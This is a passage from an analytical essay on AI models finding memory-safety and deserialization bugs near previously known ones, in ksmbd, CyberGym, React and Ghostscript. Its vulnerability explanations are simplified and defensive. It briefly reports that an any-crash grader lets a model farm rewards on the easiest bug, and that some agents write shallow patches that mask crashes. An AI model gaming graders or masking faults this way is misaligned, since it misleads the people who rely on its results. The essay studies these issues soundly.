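The second patch, Heelan's *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in kerberos authentication*, removes the early free. If the session already has a user, ksmbd now keeps that user object, compares it with the user logging in, and refuses the login if the two differ. The openEuler engineer who adapted this patch for an older kernel noted that the first patch "still has issues".

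Heelan then went back to o3's reports from the first experiment. Some contained the same inadequate fix he had written, but others included a warning that session binding made it insufficient. He concluded that, in theory, he would have fixed the Kerberos bug better with o3 than without it. He added that with so many false positives, he might not have read each report carefully enough to notice the session binding problem.

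Heelan's patch for the logoff bug, *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in session logoff* (2025), is even shorter. It only deletes the four lines that check for the user object, free it and reset the pointer. In the description, Heelan explains that another thread may be using the object, for example because a second connection has asked to bind to the session that is logging off. The function that handles such a request, `smb2_sess_setup`, uses `sess->user`. Heelan's explanation is narrower than o3's, which also listed ordinary requests such as writing to a file.

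The patch dates from 25 April 2025. In the kernel's commit history, it directly follows the second Kerberos repair. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, merged both in one batch, and the summary in his *Merge tag 'v6.15-rc4-ksmbd-server-fixes'* lists them as separate use-after-frees. The fix took longer to reach older kernels. In late November 2025, Kalashnikov (2025) was still proposing the four-line deletion for version 6.1 in *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in session logoff*.

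### How similar, and to what

Heelan called the logoff bug "similar, but novel". It was novel in that nobody had reported it. How similar it was depends on which Kerberos bug one compares it with and how much detail one includes when describing the cause.

CVE-2025-37778, the bug in the benchmark, needs only one connection. A function frees an object but leaves the pointer in place, and code handling the same request then uses that pointer. The logoff handler does reset the pointer, but it fails because it does not account for other connections. At this level of detail, the two bugs involve the same object and have the same effect, but their root causes differ. Even a complete fix to the Kerberos code would not have changed the logoff handler, and the second Kerberos patch did not change it.

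The two bugs look alike when described more generally. ksmbd does not track what is using the user object, so freeing it anywhere before the end of the session is risky, and both final patches remove an early free. CVE-2025-37924, the flaw that Heelan's first patch left behind, has the same root cause as the logoff bug even when the two are described in detail. It was in the code all along, but Heelan recognised it only after o3 had described the logoff bug, which makes the logoff bug the seed for CVE-2025-37924.

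An earlier bug that Heelan's post does not mention is arguably closer to the one o3 found than the benchmark is. It was a race in ksmbd between logging off and setting up a session, meaning an error that depends on which of two threads runs first, and it was reported through the security company Trend Micro in 2024. Namjae Jeon, ksmbd's maintainer, fixed it as CVE-2024-50086 in *ksmbd: fix user-after-free from session log off*. He introduced a reference count for sessions, so that a logoff could no longer destroy a session that another thread was using. He also put a lock around the line that marks the session as expired, but did not change the next two lines, which freed the user object and reset the pointer.

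The four bugs compare as follows:

| Bug | Handler | Object freed too early | Who could still use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-50086 | logoff | session | another thread |
| CVE-2025-37778 | Kerberos login | user | the same request |
| CVE-2025-37924 | Kerberos login | user | another thread |
| CVE-2025-37899 | logoff | user | another thread |

The 2024 bug and the one o3 found are in the same function, and the official descriptions of both involve a race between a logoff and a session setup. Jeon's patch protected the session but not the user object it points to. Whether that makes the fix incomplete depends on how broadly one defines the original bug, but a reviewer who asked what else the logoff handler frees would have found the user object immediately. Of the bugs public before o3's find, this one seems the closest to it.

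Jeon's repair was also visible in the code o3 read. The model's explanation starts from the observation that ksmbd raises the session's reference count for each request, which is what the repair made it do, but takes no reference on the user. Like the new check in `read_login` in the invented chat program, the repair was a hint in the code itself, and Heelan had not put it there.

The hint does not seem to have been obvious. After 2024, Heelan reported another session bug involving multiple connections, possibly the one he mentions reaching through session binding. Jeon's fix, *ksmbd: fix session use-after-free in multichannel connection*, changed the lines that free the user in the logoff handler so that they ran only if the pointer was not already null. Although Jeon was fixing a race between connections at the time, he and Heelan both missed another race in those lines.

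### An objection in the comments

Commenting on Heelan's post, a reader named Ryan objected that language models do not reason or understand anything and only predict which characters come next. He was therefore not surprised that the bug was "semantically related" to the one Heelan was testing with. He added that Heelan had technically discovered the related bug himself while going through the model's false positives.

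Heelan replied that he had given little thought to whether models really reason, and that readers could replace "comprehend" with "solve", a word he would also use for a fuzzer. He cared about whether he could build useful tools. He said that a system with some way to verify its results can filter out the nonsense, even if that is 99% of the output. He found it more helpful to think of a model as something like a fuzzer, from which one draws samples. Ryan replied that this cleared things up.

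The reply addresses the vocabulary and the tool's usefulness, but not the relation between the two bugs, which was the part of the objection specific to this discovery. Neither participant came back to that point.

Ryan was right that a related find was to be expected, but this doesn't depend on how language models work. Heelan had asked for one type of bug in one component, and ksmbd has had many such bugs involving its sessions. The security firm Doyensec fuzzed ksmbd and reported 23 bugs, which it lists in *ksmbd - Fuzzing Improvements and Vulnerability Discovery* (2025). Eight have "use-after-free" in their titles, and three of those are in functions that manage sessions. One of the three was the remaining use-after-free in Torvalds's batch. A person with Heelan's instructions might easily have found a bug just as closely related to the Kerberos bug.

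The details of the bug count against the stronger reading of the objection, that o3 recognised the benchmark bug's pattern in a second place. The pattern in CVE-2025-37778 is a free without a reset, and anyone looking for that would pass over the logoff handler, where the reset is on the next line. Heelan's first patch shows that even an expert could mistake the reset for a fix. To see the problem, o3 had to combine facts from several functions: two connections can share a session, the handler waits for only one of them, and the reference count protects only the session. As far as Heelan's account shows, o3 did this in one run of 100, which is evidence that it could find the bug but not that it could do so dependably.

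Doyensec's work also gives some idea of how the bugs compare with those that fuzzing finds. Its fuzzer could not have reached the Kerberos bug, because the firm left out valid Kerberos logins, which it considered impractical to simulate. Doyensec did enable multiple connections per session, and its tests covered about 70% of the functions in the file with the logoff handler, but the logoff bug is not in its list of findings. This is weak evidence that the bug was hard to find by fuzzing, because the fuzzer reused a single login for everything and the kernel's developers fixed the bug while the firm was still finding others.

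### Later searches of the same code

noperator set out to make the discovery of the Kerberos bug repeatable. The tool, Slice, first runs the permissive query through CodeQL, GitHub's system for searching code by its structure. It then discards candidates where the two functions are more than three calls apart, which left 217 of the 1,722. A small model, GPT-5 mini, checks whether each remaining candidate is plausible, and the larger GPT-5 examines the survivors. In the example run, nine reached GPT-5 and one came out, the Kerberos bug.

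Slice found the bug in all ten consecutive runs, at an average cost of $3.35. This is a large improvement on o3's 8 in 100, but it is unclear how much of it came from the newer model, since the query had already reduced the question to a list of specific pairs. noperator had also widened the query until it caught a use-after-free of this kind. The experimenter again started from the known bug, which shaped the search more directly than in Heelan's experiments.

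None of the ten runs reported the logoff bug, although the version of ksmbd that noperator used still contained it. This is probably because Slice looks for an object that one function frees and another uses along a chain of calls, while the logoff bug involves two overlapping requests. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how often a newer model would find that bug if it read the whole file as o3 did.

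In March 2026 Anthropic reported another use-after-free in ksmbd, found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, to the kernel's security team. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB* (2026), it occurs when a client logs off on one connection while a second connection bound to the same session is still handling requests. The logoff handler waits only for its own connection, as o3 had pointed out a year earlier. This time the object freed too early is the configuration of a shared folder, not the user. The April 2025 patch stopped the handler from freeing the user but did not change which connections it waits for. Making it wait for every connection bound to the session might have prevented the later bug too.

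## CyberGym and the new bugs found while reproducing old ones

The benchmark CyberGym uses 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, whereas Heelan had tested o3 on a single known bug. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to write inputs that trigger the old vulnerabilities. Some of the inputs still crashed the program after developers had patched the bug. The team identified 18 incomplete fixes and nine previously unknown vulnerabilities from these crashes. In a separate search, agents with no old bug to reproduce found 25 more. These counts are from the latest version of *CyberGym*, dated March 2026.

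### The task

All the old bugs came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. For each one, the benchmark contains the code just before the patch, the code just after it, and the fuzzer input that crashed the program. To identify the patch, the team searched the commits from the day before OSS-Fuzz recorded the bug as fixed, and took the first one after which that input no longer caused a crash. "Fixed" therefore means that one input no longer crashes the program, and other inputs may still trigger the same bug.

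In the main task, called Level 1, the agent receives the unpatched code and a short description of the bug. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions by rephrasing the developers' commit messages. Half of the descriptions have 24 words or fewer, while the median code base has about 387,000 lines. In one description, the bug is in a named function that reads a certain image format, and it occurs when one part of the file is shorter than five bytes. The agent must construct such a file.

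The agent can try its inputs on the unpatched program. The team built the programs with sanitizers, checks that stop a program when it makes a memory error and print a crash report. The report gives the type of error and the stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to it. The agent has instructions to stop as soon as the program crashes.

In CyberGym, the model received a written description of the seed bug. Big Sleep had received a diff, and o3 had received only code that happened to contain the known bug.

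### The before-and-after test

A crash does not prove that the agent triggered the bug in the description, because a large program may contain several bugs. The team checked each input as follows:

1. They ran it on the unpatched program.
2. They ran it on the patched program. If only the unpatched one crashed, the agent had reproduced the target bug.
3. If the patched program crashed too, they compared the crash with the target bug. A crash at the same location points to an incomplete fix, and a crash elsewhere points to a different bug.
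4. They ran the input on the project's latest version to see whether the fault was still there.

At Level 1, the agent has no access to the patched program. It stops when its input appears to succeed, and the researchers discover afterwards that the input does something other than reproduce the old bug.

The invented chat program from the first section can show how the sorting works. Its developers had added a length check for names in login messages but not for names in invitations. Suppose the program also has a function `log_name`, which copies the name from a logout message into another 32-byte buffer without checking its length. An agent receives the code from before the login patch and is told that a long name in a login message overflows a buffer. Four inputs would give these results:

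| Input | Before the patch | After the patch | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| login, 40-byte name | crash in `copy_name` | no crash | target reproduced |
| invitation, 40-byte name | crash in `copy_name` | crash in `copy_name` | incomplete fix |
| logout, 40-byte name | crash in `log_name` | crash in `log_name` | different bug |
| login, 20-byte name | no crash | no crash | failed attempt |

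The second and third inputs prove that the patched program still has a fault, but the classification gives little information about how closely that fault resembles the target. The logout crash counts as a different bug because it happens in another function, but it has the same root cause as the target. In both cases, the program uses a length without checking it. A single check on all incoming messages would have prevented every crash in the table.

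The rule can also group bugs that have different causes. If `read_invite` checked the length against a limit that was too high, the invitation would still crash `copy_name`. This would look like an incomplete fix, although the mistake would be in code that the login patch never touched. The stack traces would end in the same function but have different callers, so whether they match depends on how much of the trace one compares.

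### What the crashes turned out to be

Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed patched programs in 60 projects. They compared the crash reports using fuzzywuzzy, a library that scores how similar two texts are, and inspected the candidates by hand. They counted 18 incomplete fixes in 15 projects.

Of the 759 inputs, 35 also crashed the latest version of the project. The team analysed these by hand, removed duplicates, and was left with nine zero-days, which had gone unnoticed for an average of 969 days.

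The other 724 inputs, about 95%, crashed an old version but not the current one. Developers had since either fixed the fault or incidentally removed it with other code changes. An agent that hits such a bug has found one other than its target, but the maintainers often learned of it long ago.

The same is true of the one incomplete fix that the paper describes in detail. GDAL, a library for reading maps and satellite images, uses another library, libjpeg, to decode JPEG pictures. When libjpeg hits an error, it calls error-handling functions that the host program is supposed to provide. GDAL had not provided all of them, so a damaged picture could make the program call a function that did not exist. GDAL's maintainers needed three commits to fix this. The benchmark used the first commit as the patch, and the agents' input crashed the patched program at the same location.

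This bug is very close to the target bug, with the same location and general cause. The agents arguably did what the task asked, since they triggered the bug in the description. Their input didn't count as a reproduction only because the first commit had not fully fixed the bug. GDAL's maintainers also already knew about the problem and had completed the fix in two later commits. The paper's phrase "historically incomplete patches" allows for this.

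The introduction of the March 2026 version still gives the counts as 17 incomplete fixes and ten zero-days. One count later rose by one and the other fell by one, a change the paper does not explain. The team may have moved a single find from one group to the other. If so, the boundary between the two groups was hard to draw even for people who had the code and the crash reports.

### Search without a target

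For the open-ended search, the team built the latest versions of 431 projects that OSS-Fuzz supports, with 1,748 programs to test. The agents received the code, but no description or old bug to work from, and had to make the programs crash in any way they could. They found seven zero-days with GPT-4.1 and 22 with the newer GPT-5. Four appeared in both sets, so the total was 25 distinct zero-days.

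These 25 and the nine from the reproduction task make up the 34 zero-days in the paper's abstract. Almost three quarters of the total therefore came from runs without a seed bug. The two searches used different models and different numbers of attempts, so the totals do not show whether having a target helps or hinders discovery.

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, contains a better comparison, in which the team gave the same agent different amounts of information about the same tasks. Without the description, the agent reproduced far fewer of the target bugs but found slightly more bugs that remained after the patch. The team attributes this to an agent exploring more when it has less information. If so, the descriptions probably did little to lead agents to the other bugs, although looking for a target may still have brought them to the right part of the code.

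Most of the 34 zero-days appear to be less serious than the bugs in SQLite and ksmbd. Thirteen were null-pointer dereferences and 11 were stack overflows, in which a program runs out of space for nested function calls, for instance when a file has too many layers of nested data. Both kinds usually cause only a crash. The rest were six out-of-bounds reads, one out-of-bounds write, two reads from invalid addresses, and one double free, in which a program frees the same memory twice. These counts cover both searches and don't separate out the nine bugs from the reproduction task.

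### What the team claimed about novelty

Wang and colleagues claim that the vulnerabilities were previously unknown, but not that they were unlike earlier ones. For the first version, they checked by hand whether anyone had already disclosed the 17 bugs they had found, and two were public but still unpatched. This kind of check shows whether a bug is already known, without identifying the known bug it most resembles.

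The CyberGym paper describes the zero-days only by their common patterns: too little error handling, missing boundary checks, and excessive recursion or nesting. Thousands of older bugs fit these patterns. The paper doesn't compare each zero-day with the older bug its agent was trying to reproduce, so readers can't tell whether the two shared a function, a root cause or only a project.

The team also argues that agents complement fuzzers, because the agents found bugs that OSS-Fuzz had missed despite long testing. The evidence for this is better than for Big Sleep's first SQLite bug, which was only about seven weeks old. The nine CyberGym bugs had existed for much longer in projects that OSS-Fuzz was testing, so they were hard for its fuzzers to find. They may still be closely related to bugs that those fuzzers had found before.

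### Later use and criticism

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) used CyberGym to measure discovery as well as reproduction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new vulnerabilities in 5% of cases, compared with about 2% for Claude Sonnet 4. With 30 attempts at each task, Sonnet 4.5 found them in over 33% of projects. Anthropic explains "new" as previously undiscovered but does not mention testing the inputs on current versions or sorting the crashes by hand. In the Berkeley team's data, only 35 of 759 inputs that crashed a patched program still crashed the latest version. If Anthropic counted crashes after the patch without further checks, many of its new vulnerabilities were probably incomplete fixes or bugs that developers had since removed.

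Brumley (2026), in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, criticises CyberGym and other benchmarks for assuming that a program contains one relevant vulnerability. Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and works for Bugcrowd, a security company that supplies training tasks of this kind to AI companies. He says a grader with one intended answer may give no credit for a different, valid bug, while a grader that accepts any crash lets a model collect rewards repeatedly for the easiest bug. Two crashing inputs may also expose the same bug. His system groups crashes by stack trace, but he treats a distinct trace as useful evidence of a separate bug, not proof.

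The objection applies more to CyberGym's scores than to its count of zero-days, because the team removed duplicates from that count by hand. The scores are also much less useful now for comparing models. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, the best systems reproduced about 20% of the target bugs when the benchmark appeared, and several companies now report more than 90%. TrendAI, another security company, reports 97%. depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures came from inputs that had triggered a different bug, or from descriptions that did not match the patch.

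A newer benchmark, Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), applies the before-and-after test to more recent bugs and gives the agent no description of them. An input generally passes only if it crashes the vulnerable version and not the fixed one. An agent that finds a real but different bug therefore fails, although it was not told which bug to find. The Berkeley team had used inputs that also crashed the fixed version as leads to new vulnerabilities.

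*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up benchmark by some of CyberGym's creators. An agent receives only the code and has to find a bug, trigger it and write a patch. The graders check that the patch stops the agent's own crash and that the program's tests still pass. They then run the original fuzzer's input on the patched program. If that input no longer causes a crash, they conclude that the agent found the intended bug. Otherwise, they conclude that it found a different one.

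With GPT-5.4, agents found and patched a bug in 65.9% of the 920 tasks, but the patch stopped the original crash in only 22.2% of tasks. By this measure, about two thirds of the successful runs patched a different bug. Shi and colleagues count both results as successes. They note that a project often contains several vulnerabilities and that one root cause may appear as different vulnerabilities.

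This check comes closer to comparing causes than matching crash locations does, because it tests whether one repair removes both bugs. The result still depends on which repair the agent chooses. In the unpatched chat program, an agent might discover the invitation bug and add a length check inside `copy_name`. That would also stop the login crash, so the agent would get credit for finding the login bug. If it added the check to `read_invite` instead, the login message would still crash the program, and the graders would record the same discovery as a different bug. Shi and colleagues also saw a small number of shallow patches, which block the crash where it appears but leave the underlying mistake in place. An agent that finds the intended bug but patches it this way may fail the check.

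## Codex and the React bugs that followed React2Shell

CyberGym's agents came across new bugs while reproducing old ones. The same thing happened outside a benchmark in December 2025. A security engineer was using OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to study React2Shell, a critical flaw in the web library React, when he found another flaw in the same packages. Several news sites credited him and the model with three new vulnerabilities, but React's developers credit him with one.

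### A flaw in decoding requests

React is a JavaScript library for building user interfaces. React Server Components let developers run parts of an application on the web server instead of in the visitor's browser. The browser can call certain functions on the server, known as Server Functions, by sending a request. The server then deserializes the request, which means decoding its text into values the program can use.

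React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) was a mistake in this decoding. According to CERT-EU's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025), it let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. Lachlan Davidson found the flaw, and his research partner explains on sylvie.fyi that React's message format, Flight, did not properly check the types of the values it received. A malicious request could therefore reach functions it should not have been able to.

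React2Shell got the maximum severity score of 10, and attackers soon exploited it. Davidson writes in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) that he reported it to Meta on 29 November. React and Vercel, the company behind the React framework Next.js, disclosed it and released patches on 3 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *React.js Hit by Maximum-Severity 'React2Shell' Vulnerability* notes that the name alludes to Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability from 2021.

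### The work with Codex

The engineer was Andrew MacPherson of Privy, which makes software for digital wallets. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), which announced a newer model on 18 December, describes his work as a test of how well GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could assist with real vulnerability research. MacPherson first asked the model to examine React's patch and identify the vulnerability it fixed. That failed, and so did a larger number of follow-up prompts. He then guided the model through the steps a human researcher might take: setting up a local test environment, working out where an attacker could get in, and fuzzing the system. OpenAI writes that while the model was trying to reproduce React2Shell, it "surfaced unexpected behaviors", which led to the discovery of new vulnerabilities within "a single week".

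The next day, MacPherson (2025), in *Finding React vulnerabilities as part of our security work at Privy*, described a smaller role for the model. He wrote that it had sped up time-consuming tasks, such as reasoning across a large code base and improving test programs, but had not "found" vulnerabilities on its own. He also described a more practical goal of understanding React2Shell, checking the patch and assessing the risk to software built with React.

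The two accounts largely agree on the method, since OpenAI also calls the successful part of the process expert-guided. Neither includes the prompts, a log or the number of attempts, and OpenAI says MacPherson also used "other coding agents". Readers therefore cannot tell how much GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contributed, whereas Google had at least published the steps of one Big Sleep run.

In the failed first attempt, the model had the patch for the seed bug but still could not identify the bug. Neither account makes clear whether MacPherson and the model had reproduced React2Shell before the new behaviour appeared. If they had not, they are unlikely to have found the new flaw by recognising React2Shell's pattern elsewhere, and the patch would have helped mainly by showing them which code to test.

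### A week or less than a day

The timeline in React's post on the follow-up bugs (React, 2025) is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "single week". MacPherson reported the new flaw, a source code leak, on 3 December, the same day React2Shell became public. OpenAI and MacPherson both say he was studying a vulnerability that React had already disclosed. On these dates, the failed prompts, test set-up, fuzzing and report together took less than a day.

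The week may include later work, such as investigating other odd behaviour or checking the finding, because React did not publish the leak until 11 December. React's timeline may also have a wrong date, or MacPherson may have started before the official disclosure, but no published account supports either explanation. OpenAI's statement that he found and disclosed the flaw "just last week" fits the date of publication, not the date of his report.

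If React's date is right, MacPherson had a patch and a general description to learn from when he found the leak, but no working public exploit. Davidson writes that one began circulating only about 30 hours after the disclosure. React2Shell was therefore a less informative starting point than its name suggests.

### The source code leak

The leak, CVE-2025-55183, depends on a feature of JavaScript. When a program converts a function into text, the result is normally the function's source code. React illustrates the problem with a Server Function that greets a user. In simplified form:

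```
greet(name):
    connect to database with "SECRET KEY"
    return "Hello, " + name
```

The programmer expects `name` to be text, but a malicious request could make it a Server Function. The greeting would then contain that function's code, including the secret key. An application was vulnerable only if one of its Server Functions converted an argument to text this way. Secrets that the program fetched while running, rather than storing in its code, were safe. React rated the flaw medium, with a score of 5.3, and fixed it by preventing the conversion from revealing the source code.

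### Three rounds of denial-of-service fixes

The other follow-up bugs were denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker make a server unavailable. In CVE-2025-55184, a malicious request sent React's decoder into an infinite loop, which hung the server and used up processor time. RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, reported it on 4 December, and React published a fix on 11 December.

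That fix did not prevent the attack for all types of payload (the data in a request), according to Vercel's *React Server Components security update*. React's developers found a missing case the same day, patched it and published it as CVE-2025-67779. Another researcher, Shinsaku Nomura of Bitforest, reported a denial-of-service flaw that day. React's developers don't say whether it was the same case.

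On 26 January 2026 React published a third round of fixes, covering several flaws under the number CVE-2026-23864. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-23864*, the flaws could crash a server, exhaust its memory or overload its processor, depending on which code a request reached. Users of React's 19.2 series who had installed the React2Shell patch in version 19.2.1 therefore needed three more updates to reach the safe version, 19.2.4.

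### Who found which bugs

OpenAI's announcement describes MacPherson's result twice. Near the top, it says he found "a vulnerability in React that could lead to source code exposure". Further down, it says that the React team published "three security vulnerabilities" on 11 December and that the way people found them was notable, then immediately describes MacPherson's work. Most readers would conclude that he found all three, though the announcement never states this. A diagram of the process names only the source code exposure vulnerability, CVE-2025-55183.

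News sites repeated one version or the other. VentureBeat mentioned only the leak. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Codex model, adds trusted access program for cyber defense* reported three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Underhill (2025), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2-Codex for Secure Coding*, listed three CVE numbers as results of the AI-assisted work. TMTPost's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.2-Codex to Bolster AI Coding Against Google Challenge* also credited MacPherson with three, although it quoted a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioning only one. OpenAI does not seem to have corrected the announcement, which still contained both descriptions in June 2026.

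React divides the credit differently, thanking MacPherson for the leak and RyotaK and Nomura for the denial-of-service flaws. These credits appeared in the December version of React's post and stayed in the January update. In *Next.js Security Update* (2025), the Next.js developers Josh Story and Sebastian Markbåge thank RyotaK and MacPherson jointly for the first two bugs. Their wording is compatible with React's division but does not show who reported what. Vercel's notice has the same joint credit.

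MacPherson himself writes that, besides the leak, the work at Privy led to "high-severity denial-of-service vulnerabilities", some of which other researchers had identified independently. He describes a request that hangs the server and consumes processor time, which matches CVE-2025-55184. But the only CVE number he gives for Privy's findings is CVE-2025-55183, which covers just the leak.

Both accounts could be true if MacPherson also found the infinite loop but RyotaK reported it first. React's timeline records reports rather than discoveries, and it contains no denial-of-service report from MacPherson. He was later credited with two denial-of-service bugs in Next.js, which are described in Vercel's *Summaries of CVE-2025-59471 and CVE-2025-59472*. Those are probably not the ones he meant, because they exhaust memory instead of hanging the server and have only medium severity.

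The leak is therefore the only one of the three bugs that both sides clearly connect with Codex. Underhill's list is very likely wrong about CVE-2025-67779, since the React team says it found the missing case itself.

### How close the follow-up bugs were

According to React's post, researchers found the leak and the first denial-of-service flaw while trying to exploit the patches for React2Shell. Both bugs are in the same packages as React2Shell. React describes the affected versions as the same too, but its list also includes the versions that had fixed React2Shell. Neither bug lets an attacker run code on the server, and React says the original patch still prevents React2Shell.

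The five questions from the first section give different answers for the leak and for the later denial-of-service bugs:

| Question | CVE-2025-55183 (leak) | CVE-2025-55184 (infinite loop) | CVE-2025-67779 (missed case) | CVE-2026-23864 (January flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, and did a model see it? | React2Shell's patch; yes | React2Shell's patch; unclear | CVE-2025-55184; no model mentioned | CVE-2025-55184; no model mentioned |
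| Shared code? | same packages | same packages, both in decoding | same packages, both in decoding | same packages |
| Shared root cause? | only in general terms | only in general terms | yes | probably for some |
| Would a full fix of the seed have removed it? | probably not | probably not | yes | perhaps some |
| Closer known bug? | none named | none named | none named | CVE-2025-67779, for some |

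The infinite loop resembles React2Shell in general terms but differs in detail. CERT-EU attributes React2Shell to unsafe deserialization of data in requests to Server Functions, and The Hacker News (2025) describes the cause of the loop in almost the same words. More specifically, React2Shell came from a missing type check, and adding that check did not prevent the later bug, which let decoding go on forever.

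In both the leak and React2Shell, the sender of a request could make the server handle a kind of value the programmer had not expected. But the harm in the leak came later, when an application's own code turned the value into text. Requiring every Server Function to check the types of its arguments might have prevented the leak, but React repaired React2Shell without such a rule. The leak is best described as a different fault in the same component, so it is a variant only in a loose sense.

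The leak and the loop also seem to come from separate mistakes. Story and Markbåge list the loop as affecting Next.js from version 13.3, but the leak only from version 15.0, two major versions later.

CVE-2025-67779 is much closer to its seed, which is CVE-2025-55184 rather than React2Shell. It had the same effect and remained because the first fix didn't cover some types of payload, much as the login patch in the invented chat program didn't cover invitations. The January flaws are harder to classify. The React team says the earlier fixes were incomplete, which makes some of the new flaws look like further missed cases. Others exhausted memory or crashed the server, and those might have remained even after a perfect fix for the infinite loop. The Linux bugs that followed a kernel flaw called Copy Fail form a longer chain of the same kind.

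### Why many people were searching the same code

React's developers wrote in a post that critical vulnerabilities commonly "uncover follow‑up vulnerabilities", because researchers examine the adjacent code and try variations of the attack to get around the first patch. They compared the React bugs with those reported after Log4Shell and said that such disclosures are generally a sign of a healthy response. MacPherson's post makes the same argument in similar terms.

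The explanation fits the leak and the infinite loop well, but CVE-2025-67779 less well. That CVE was needed because React's own fix for a follow-up bug had missed a case. More scrutiny exposed the omission quickly but did not cause it.

The attention also makes the leak weaker evidence of what Codex can do. RyotaK reported the infinite loop one day after MacPherson reported the leak, and by late January React had credited six outside researchers with follow-up bugs. React does not say which tools the other five used, so some of them may also have used AI. Either way, the code evidently still contained several flaws that a skilled person could find soon after learning where to look. MacPherson knew where to look and chose the methods, and he did not publish a comparison with a search done without Codex.

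## Claude Opus 4.6 and the Ghostscript commit history

MacPherson started from a vulnerability that React had just disclosed and told Codex which methods to try. In a run that Anthropic described two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 chose both the method and the earlier bug. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026 and announced the same day that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic described three of them. The one in Ghostscript is a close variant of a bug whose fix the model had found in the project's commit history.

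### The set-up

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic put the model in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of open-source projects, standard utilities, Python, debuggers and fuzzers. They gave the model no special instructions for using these tools and built no custom software to guide it towards vulnerabilities, because they wanted to test what it could do "out of the box".

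The researchers concentrated on memory corruption because a crash or a sanitizer report can confirm it, while a program with a logic error keeps running normally. The model reviewed the crashes, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by severity. Anthropic's researchers then checked each bug in the first round and wrote the patches by hand. Outside researchers joined them as the number of bugs grew. Carlini and colleagues do not quote the prompt, so it is unclear how much they told the model about the task.

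### From the commit history to a crash

Ghostscript is a widely used program for processing PDF and PostScript files. Claude Opus 4.6 first tried fuzzing it and then analysed the code manually, but found nothing significant either way. It then turned to the commit history, where it soon noticed a commit that looked relevant to security.

According to Cyber Security News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Released with Improved Cybersecurity*, this commit had added bounds checks for a stack used in handling fonts. The model inferred that the code must have been vulnerable before the change, but this was only an n-day, a bug that had already been fixed. It then searched for other calls to the same function and found one in `gdevpsfx.c` without the new checks. It confirmed the bug by making a file that crashed Ghostscript.

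### The missing check

Descriptions of the run identify the seed commit by what it changed and don't include its number. The function involved is very probably `gs_type1_blend`, judging by Ghostscript's source code.

In a Type 1 font, an old Adobe format, each character is a small program called a charstring. The program puts numbers on a stack, and its instructions take them off. Multiple Master fonts are Type 1 fonts that contain several designs of the same character, such as a light and a bold one, which software can mix to get a weight in between. In Ghostscript, the function `gs_type1_blend` does the mixing. According to a comment in the copy of the code kept by Gentoo, a Linux distribution, the stack should hold the values to mix, then the number of values, then the routine number.

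That count comes from the font file, and whoever made the file can set it to any number. If a font supplies four values but gives the count as 400, a function that uses the count without checking it will read far outside the stack.

The code in `gdevpsfx.c` converts Type 1 charstrings to a newer format. In version 10.07.0 from Artifex, the company that develops Ghostscript, two checks come directly before the call. An old copy on the code-hosting site Launchpad, from about 2007, has neither. In simplified form, the difference is:

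```
  blend:
+   if the stack is empty: reject the font
+   if the count leads outside the stack: reject the font
    gs_type1_blend(...)
```

The call had therefore probably been unsafe for almost two decades, although Ghostscript's developers had worked on this problem before. A bug report by Preining, of the typesetting project TeX Live, quotes a June 2013 commit that added "some lower bounds checking" to one of the Type 1 interpreters used for PDF output. The description fits `gdevpsfx.c`. The current file also checks that at least two numbers are on the stack before a call of this kind, which the 2007 copy does not. This check ensures that a count exists, but not that the count is correct. If it dates from 2013, a developer searched this code for missing checks and overlooked one.

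The 2013 commit is probably not the one the model found, because the model's seed had protected a different caller.

### How close the two bugs are

The Ghostscript pair closely matches the invented chat program, whose developers added a length check to `read_login` but not to `read_invite`. Both Ghostscript bugs involve the same function, and the root cause of each is a caller that passes it an unchecked count from an untrusted font. The missing checks belong in separate callers.

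A check inside `gs_type1_blend` would have removed both bugs, so in Stone's terms the earlier patch was not comprehensive. The two bugs are about as similar as React's infinite loop and the case its first fix missed, and much more similar than Big Sleep's first SQLite find and the earlier bug it was related to.

No other public bug seems closer to the one Claude found than the seed is. stack.watch's *Ghostscript Artifex Ghostscript*, a list of the program's CVEs, includes a 2025 overflow that also involves a font's blend data (CVE-2025-27830), but it occurs in different files, when Ghostscript writes the data out.

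As before, the fix for the bug the model found went into the caller, and `gdevpsfx.c` was missing at least one more check. A stack overflow in the same file became public in September 2026 as CVE-2026-103226. In version 10.07.0, the function that starts a charstring's subroutines increments a counter each time without checking whether there is room for another. Even a perfect fix for the blending bug would not have fixed this one, though a full audit of the file might have caught it.

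### A seed the model chose

Google's researchers had filtered SQLite's commits by hand before giving them to Big Sleep, but nobody filtered Ghostscript's commits for Opus 4.6. It had to decide that the history was worth reading, recognise a security fix among many ordinary changes, identify the mistake it corrected and look for other places where that mistake might occur.

If finding the right places to look is a large part of security research, as Glazunov and Brand observed, these decisions are part of the skill that Anthropic was measuring. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), argues that the whole field suits language models unusually well because it consists of pattern-driven search problems, with a huge public collection of those patterns to learn from. On his view, a model that looks for an old fix is doing the job properly.

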